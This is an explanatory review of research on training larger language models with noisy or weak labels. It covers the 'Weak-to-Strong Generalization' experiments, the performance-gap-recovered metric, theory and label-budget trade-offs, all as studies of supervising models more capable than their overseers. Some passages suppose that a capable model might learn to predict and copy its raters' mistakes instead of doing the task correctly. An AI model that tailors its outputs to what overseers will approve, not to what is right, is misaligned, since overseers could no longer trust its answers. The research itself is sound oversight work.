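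In another of their experiments, they trained models on two versions of the data, one with 5% human errors and one with the crowd's majority labels, about 79.5% of which were right. The models they selected both scored 89.3% on the noisy test labels for their own version. On the experts' labels, the model trained with 5% human errors scored 92.8%, while the model trained on the crowd's labels scored 82.0%, only slightly better than the crowd itself. This is close to what the perfect learner does with the second annotator's film reviews.

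A model can also learn a bias in how often annotators use each label. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024) examines DeBERTa-v3-base after fine-tuning on a partly mislabeled dataset about whether texts are consistent with each other. Where the original labels were right, the correct answer was "consistent" 36% of the time, and the model gave that answer 35% of the time. Where the original labels were wrong, the correct answer was "consistent" 58% of the time, but the model gave that answer only 36% of the time.

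Neither of these studies tests how much accuracy models of different sizes lose to human errors. Chong and colleagues compared 13 language models on the related task of finding wrong labels among held-out examples when 5% of the labels contained human errors. A model flags a label if it gives that label a low probability. Models with lower loss were much better at this, and Chong and colleagues also report a relationship with model size. Because a model that flags an error has evidently not fully learned it, this result is some evidence that better models learn fewer human errors when errors are rare.

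### A test at matched error rates

To settle the question, researchers could extend the earlier design for isolating size, which trains one model family on symmetric, asymmetric and human errors at matching rates. They would need to add errors that follow a simple cue, such as length, and errors made by a weaker model. They could also vary the rate of real errors. *Beyond Synthetic Noise* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2019) did this by replacing between 0% and 80% of the training images in two datasets with wrongly labelled images from web searches, and made matching versions with symmetric noise. But many of the web images show things outside all of the dataset's classes, so a model learns less about confusing one class with another than it would from annotators' mistakes.

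The researchers would need to count how often each model reproduces wrong labels, both on the training set and on new examples. A model that often labels unseen film reviews negative when they are long and positive has learned the annotator's habit. Comparing the two counts at each model size would show whether larger models learn the pattern or just memorize more exceptions.

If the pattern of the errors explains the conflicting results on model size, the accuracy drop should shrink or stay level as models grow under random flips, and increase under at least some of the patterned errors. If it shrinks under every kind of error, larger models are more robust in general. If it depends on the kind of error but changes little with size, the data matter more than size. Burns and colleagues already had a suitable model family and label sets with matched error rates, but in discussing those label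 sets they compare the kinds of error without describing how the effect of each changes with the size of the student.

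## Supervising models more capable than their supervisors

Developers train assistants such as ChatGPT partly by rewarding the answers that human raters prefer, which works as long as the raters can tell good answers from bad ones. If a model writes a million lines of complicated code, the raters may be unable to check whether the code is safe, and some of their labels will be wrong. A model much more capable than its raters might learn to do the task correctly despite those mistakes, or it might learn to predict what the raters would say, mistakes included.

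Burns and colleagues studied this problem by analogy, with small language models in place of the human raters:

1. They fine-tuned a small model, the weak supervisor, on correct labels for part of a dataset and had it label the rest.
2. They fine-tuned a larger model, the strong student, on those weak labels.
3. They fine-tuned another copy of the larger model on correct labels. Its score, the ceiling, shows what the student could have achieved.

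### Performance gap recovered

Performance gap recovered (PGR) is the share of the distance between supervisor and ceiling that the student covers:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor}}.$$

If the supervisor scores 60%, the ceiling is 80% and the student scores 70%, the PGR is 50%. A student that scores the same as its supervisor has a PGR of 0%.

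Performance gap recovered (PGR) becomes unreliable when the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling is small. In *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025), a supervisor solved 11.4% of 500 maths problems, the ceiling was 19.6% and a student reached 21.2%, for a PGR of 120%. On 5,000 problems the PGR was 99%. With a gap of 8.2 points, one more correct answer from the student among the 500 raises PGR by 2.4 points.

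PGR can also rise while the accuracy drop gets worse. The accuracy drop is the ceiling minus the student's score, so it equals the gap multiplied by $1-\text{PGR}$. Suppose the same supervisor, at 60%, labels data for two students:

| Student | Ceiling | Score after weak labels | PGR | Accuracy drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 80% | 70% | 50% | 10 points |
| Large | 95% | 80% | 57% | 15 points |

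The large student has higher accuracy and a higher PGR, but it loses more accuracy to the wrong labels. It would need a PGR of 71% to keep the drop at 10 points. A PGR that rises with model size therefore doesn't by itself show that larger models lose less accuracy to label noise.

### Results by student size

The models all came from the GPT-4 family and shared an architecture and pretraining data, but their pretraining compute varied by a factor of about ten million. Using one family avoids the differences between families that complicate most comparisons of language models, although model size and compute still increased together. The tasks were 22 yes-or-no language benchmarks, chess puzzles in which the model finds the best move, and reward modelling, in which the model predicts which of two answers a human rater preferred.

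| Task | PGR after ordinary fine-tuning | As the student grows |
|---|---|---|
| Language benchmarks | Above 20% even with very weak supervisors, often above 50% for the largest students | Rises |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0% with the smallest supervisors, sometimes above 40% when the gap is small | Falls |
| Reward modelling | About 10%, seldom above 20% | Roughly constant |

Students almost always beat their supervisors, but the effect of student size varied by task. On chess, larger students of a given supervisor gained little accuracy while the ceiling kept rising. Some students of very weak supervisors did worse than a model of the same size with no fine-tuning.

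Some of the difference between chess and language may come from the training set-up. Chess students trained for five epochs without early stopping, and language students for at most two. The language labels were also probabilities, so a label of 0.55 conveyed the supervisor's uncertainty, while each chess label was a single move. Burns and colleagues did not vary these settings separately.

"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" also tested a chain of supervisors of increasing size. The smallest model supervised a slightly larger one, which then labelled data for the next size up. On chess, this raised the performance gap recovered (PGR) compared with having the smallest model supervise each student directly, especially for the largest students. The same method helped only a little on the language tasks and not at all on reward modelling.

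### Larger students copy fewer mistakes

Burns and colleagues measured copying by counting how often the student gave the supervisor's answer on test questions. Suppose a supervisor is right on 70% of yes-or-no questions, and two students both repeat 95% of its correct answers. The small student also repeats 60% of the supervisor's wrong answers, and the large one repeats 40%. A student that disagrees with a wrong answer must be right, so the small student would score 78.5% and the large one 84.5%.

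In the experiments, larger students agreed less with their supervisors on all three kinds of task. On the language tasks, agreement fell most where the supervisor was wrong. On chess, a student that disagrees with its supervisor can still be wrong, because most positions have many other bad moves. This may be why larger chess students copied their supervisors less but also recovered less of the gap.

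An extra term in the training loss reduced copying further. The term makes each example's target a weighted average of the weak label and the student's own answer after rounding it to yes or no. This lets the student keep an answer it is confident about. If the weak label gives "yes" a probability of 0.3 and the student leans towards "yes", a weight of 0.75 on the student's answer makes the target 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1, or about 0.83.

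For the smallest supervisor and the largest student on the language tasks, this confidence loss raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%, but it made small students slightly worse. The loss also had a higher weight for the largest students (0.75 instead of 0.5), so the results with it don't isolate the effect of size. The rounding relied on the two classes being about equally common, and in practice a supervisor may not know whether they are.

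### Overfitting within a single epoch

When the gap between supervisor and student was wide, the student's true accuracy often rose and then began to fall well before the end of the first epoch. With small gaps, it usually rose throughout training. The early fall happens because the student learns which kinds of mistake the supervisor makes. It can't be memorizing individual labels through repetition, because it has seen each example at most once by then.

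Students far more capable than their supervisors overfit most, but larger students also copy fewer mistakes. Both can be true if a large student starts out knowing the right answer to many questions that its supervisor gets wrong. It can lose some of that knowledge during training and still copy fewer mistakes than a small student, which never knew the answers.

Stopping each run when true accuracy peaked raised performance gap recovered (PGR) by about 5 points on reward modelling and 15 on the language tasks. On the language tasks, this was 10 points better than stopping when the student best matched held-out weak labels. Burns and colleagues call stopping at peak true accuracy cheating, because it needs correct labels that a real supervisor would lack. Picking the best of many noisy measurements also slightly overstates the gain.

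Standard remedies for label noise brought no significant improvement. The researchers tried stronger weight decay, dropout, LoRA at several ranks and a loss function designed to resist wrong labels, though they did not tune these methods carefully. Still, the failures make sense if a weak model's mistakes follow patterns, which even a low-rank adapter can learn.

### When theory predicts that a larger student will do better

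Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, argue that a student improves on its supervisor when it can't copy the supervisor's mistakes without making others. Suppose a supervisor labels 1,000 positive film reviews and wrongly calls 200 of them negative. By copying 100 of those mistakes, the student would match 100 more of the supervisor's labels. But if 200 correctly labelled reviews resemble those 100, and the student gives similar reviews the same label, it would also call those 200 negative and lose 200 matches. The student that best fits the supervisor's labels therefore doesn't copy the mistakes. If only 50 correctly labelled reviews resembled the 100, copying would gain more matches than it lost, and the best-fitting student would copy them.

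Lang and colleagues call this property expansion. It depends on which reviews the student treats as similar, so the student's features matter more than its size. In their example, the supervisor is a pair of rules that label a review positive if it contains "incredible" and negative if it contains "horrible". A student that only counts words can copy the rules exactly and learn nothing more. A linear classifier on features from SentenceBERT, a pretrained text model, did better than the rules. A larger student should gain if its features place mislabelled reviews among correctly labelled ones of the same kind, but it could lose if it has enough capacity to treat the mislabelled reviews as a separate group.

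A student can also outperform its supervisor when it is able to copy the supervisor's labels perfectly. Wu and Sahai (2025), in *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting*, study linear classifiers with many more features than examples. The supervisor's features are a subset of the student's, and the feature that determines the true label stands out more among the student's. In the limit of large datasets, the supervisor's accuracy is no better than chance. With few weak labels the student also guesses at random, but above a certain number it becomes almost perfectly accurate, even though it fits every weak label. The overfitting is benign even though the supervisor's errors aren't random, because each weak label is slightly correlated with the true one and the student's better features let it combine this information across examples.

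Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, show that the student's regularization matters too. In their first model, supervisor and student are both ridge regressions on the same features. The student can beat its supervisor only if the supervisor's penalty was too small, so that the student's own penalty removes some of the noise the supervisor had fitted. What the student then needs depends on how many features it has for each weak label:

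- With fewer features than weak labels, any sufficiently small penalty makes the student better than its supervisor.
- With more features than weak labels, only a middle range of penalties works, and in some cases no penalty does.

If a developer enlarges the student without adding weak labels, a penalty that used to work may stop working. Xue and colleagues found a similar problem when they widened networks and kept the penalty fixed.

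In a second model, the student's pretraining has strengthened a direction close to the true pattern. A student with good enough features can beat even a supervisor with the best possible penalty. Moniri and Hassani also analyse a task that combines an easy skill with a hard one. The supervisor learns only the easy skill. The student has the hard skill from pretraining, and after a single training step on the supervisor's labels it has both. Training on those labels for too long could make it forget the hard skill, which would resemble the overfitting that Burns and colleagues observed.

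Student size appears explicitly in a result by Xu, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*. Their inequality has the form

$$\text{student's error} \le \text{supervisor's error} - (\text{misfit} - \epsilon),$$

where the misfit is how far the student's predictions differ from the supervisor's. The remainder $\epsilon$ vanishes if the student predicts the average of all the supervisors that could have produced it. In a ridge-regression example, enlarging the student drives $\epsilon$ to zero while the misfit settles at a positive constant. A large enough student is then certain to beat its supervisor on average, but growing it further adds little. Averaging removes the quirks of one supervisor's training run. It would not remove a mistake that every such supervisor makes.

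A student can outperform its supervisor without having more capacity, however. In Zeinalpour and Najafi's linear model, the two have the same capacity. When they give the student more random features and its performance is limited by width rather than by the number of labels, it outperforms the supervisor only once its width passes a threshold. Past that threshold, more weak labels help.

These students use no penalty on large weights. *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (2026) allows one and finds that a well-chosen student can improve with data at the fastest possible rate, in some cases even when the variance of the supervisor's predictions doesn't shrink. According to Zeinalpour and Najafi, more labels and greater width generally help in that model once the penalty is tuned.

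### Many weak labels or a few correct ones

A supervisor can usually produce more weak labels easily, but they don't always help. Burns and colleagues expect a student that fits unlimited weak labels to imitate its supervisor perfectly, with a PGR of zero. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) found a similar result in language models trained on 8 billion to 512 billion tokens of a smaller model's output. Larger students beat their teacher only when this data was limited. With enough of it, their loss rose again until it matched the teacher's.

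Paying for some correct labels is an alternative. Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, assigned an invented price of one dollar to a correct label and 10 cents to a weak one. They fine-tuned Llama-3 8B on labels from a model with 0.5 billion parameters and then on correct labels, and looked for the best mixture at each budget. Here are the average results on three yes-or-no tasks:

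| Budget in dollars | Best accuracy | Share of labels that were weak |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | 60% | 100% |
| 65 | 70% | 100% |
| 257 | 77% | 90% |
| 1,025 | 82% | 30% |
| 4,097 | 87% | 0% |

The formula for random flips would not predict this. In another of their experiments, the weak labels were 70.2% accurate. If the errors were random, each weak label would be worth $(1-2\times0.298)^2$, or about 16%, of a correct one, so at a tenth of the price weak labels would be the better buy at every budget. In the experiments, they were the better buy only at small budgets, probably because a weak model's errors don't cancel out as more labels are added.

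Mallen and Belrose also varied the size of the student, on a benchmark of exam questions called MMLU. Between 256 and 1,024 correct labels did not reliably bring out what Llama-3 8B knew, but brought out most of what the 70-billion-parameter version knew. GPT-4o-mini reached 92% accuracy with about 10 examples. Larger students therefore needed fewer correct labels, which makes buying correct labels more attractive as models grow. Mallen and Belrose call this weak evidence because GPT-4o-mini had already been trained further after pretraining, and OpenAI's fine-tuning service works differently from their own set-up.

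Fine-tuning a model on weak labels can make the right answers easier to read from its features, even when the labels are often wrong. On some of their language tasks, Burns and colleagues trained a linear readout on correct labels. It scored 72% on the pretrained model's features and 78% on the features of a model already fine-tuned on weak labels. Full fine-tuning on correct labels reached 82%.

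### Tests since 2023

The finding that PGR rises with student size on language tasks still rests mainly on the 2023 experiments, whose largest student was GPT-4. Later studies have tested parts of the picture:

- *EnsemW2S* (2025) repeated the design with Pythia models of many sizes and combined several weak supervisors into one. This improved the students consistently, except where the models were too small to learn the task. The paper's aim was to improve PGR at each size, though, and it does not settle how PGR changes with student size.
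- *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) used 15 of the same language tasks and paired four supervisors of 1 to 3 billion parameters with three students of 7 to 9 billion. It treats the student's gain as a matter of complementary knowledge, meaning things that one model knows and the other doesn't. The students are too close in size to show a trend.
- Mallen and Belrose found the confidence loss ineffective for Llama-3 8B. This agrees with the 2023 results, in which it helped only when the gap between the models was large.

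In *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, Lu and Liu (2026) tested weak supervision during pretraining, where the student learns from real text and a teacher's predictions at the same time. Their main student had 1.7 billion parameters. With a 0.7-billion-parameter teacher that had read the same amount of text, the student's perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) was 0.3% worse on the kind of text it trained on and 1.6% better on other kinds. Its benchmark accuracy rose by only about 0.3 percentage points (0.7%) from a baseline of 40.1%. They chose the best of six mixtures of real text and teacher predictions for each measure, which makes finding a gain more likely. Mixtures generally worked better than the teacher's predictions alone. These results suggest that a weak teacher can add something to real text, which is easier than replacing it.

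The overfitting result has held up better than the effect of student size. *Distillation Scaling Laws* found in a different setting that large students eventually learn to imitate a smaller model. The theory of Zeinalpour and Najafi predicts the same for students limited by the number of labels rather than by their width.

### Optimistic and pessimistic readings

Optimists can argue that a capable model already knows how to do most of what its supervisor wants, so the labels only have to show it which task to do. The language results fit this argument. PGR rose with student size, larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes, and a simple change to the loss recovered most of the gap.

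One reason for pessimism is that reward modelling, the task closest to how developers train assistants, had the lowest PGR. Additional training on the text of the conversations, without the raters' preferences, raised PGR by 10 to 20 percentage points. Also using correct labels to decide when to stop training brought it to 30% to 40%, still well short of the ceiling.

Burns and colleagues note that their results may look too good, partly because their students had no special reason to be good at imitating small language models. Future models will have read enormous amounts of human writing and will be good at predicting what people think. If so, larger students might copy human mistakes more faithfully, the reverse of what happened with model supervisors. Scaria and colleagues saw something similar with consistently false answers. The errors of people and small models may differ in other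 ways too.

The other difference is that the students had probably seen versions of many of the tasks in pretraining, such as simple science questions on web forums. A model with abilities beyond any human's can't have read examples of people using them, so fine-tuning may have more trouble bringing them out. As a partial check, the researchers used AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, to supervise models pretrained with DINO, a method that uses no labels. The students became much more accurate than AlexNet, which shows that a student doesn't need to have seen the task's labels in pretraining. But people are good at recognizing objects, so this check doesn't test abilities beyond any human's.

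The optimistic reading is therefore better supported when the student already knows the answers and is not especially good at predicting its supervisor's mistakes. Human supervision of a superhuman model might meet neither condition. Burns and colleagues suggest a more direct test, in which third graders label data for the strongest available models and researchers check whether the results look the same as when weak models supply the labels.
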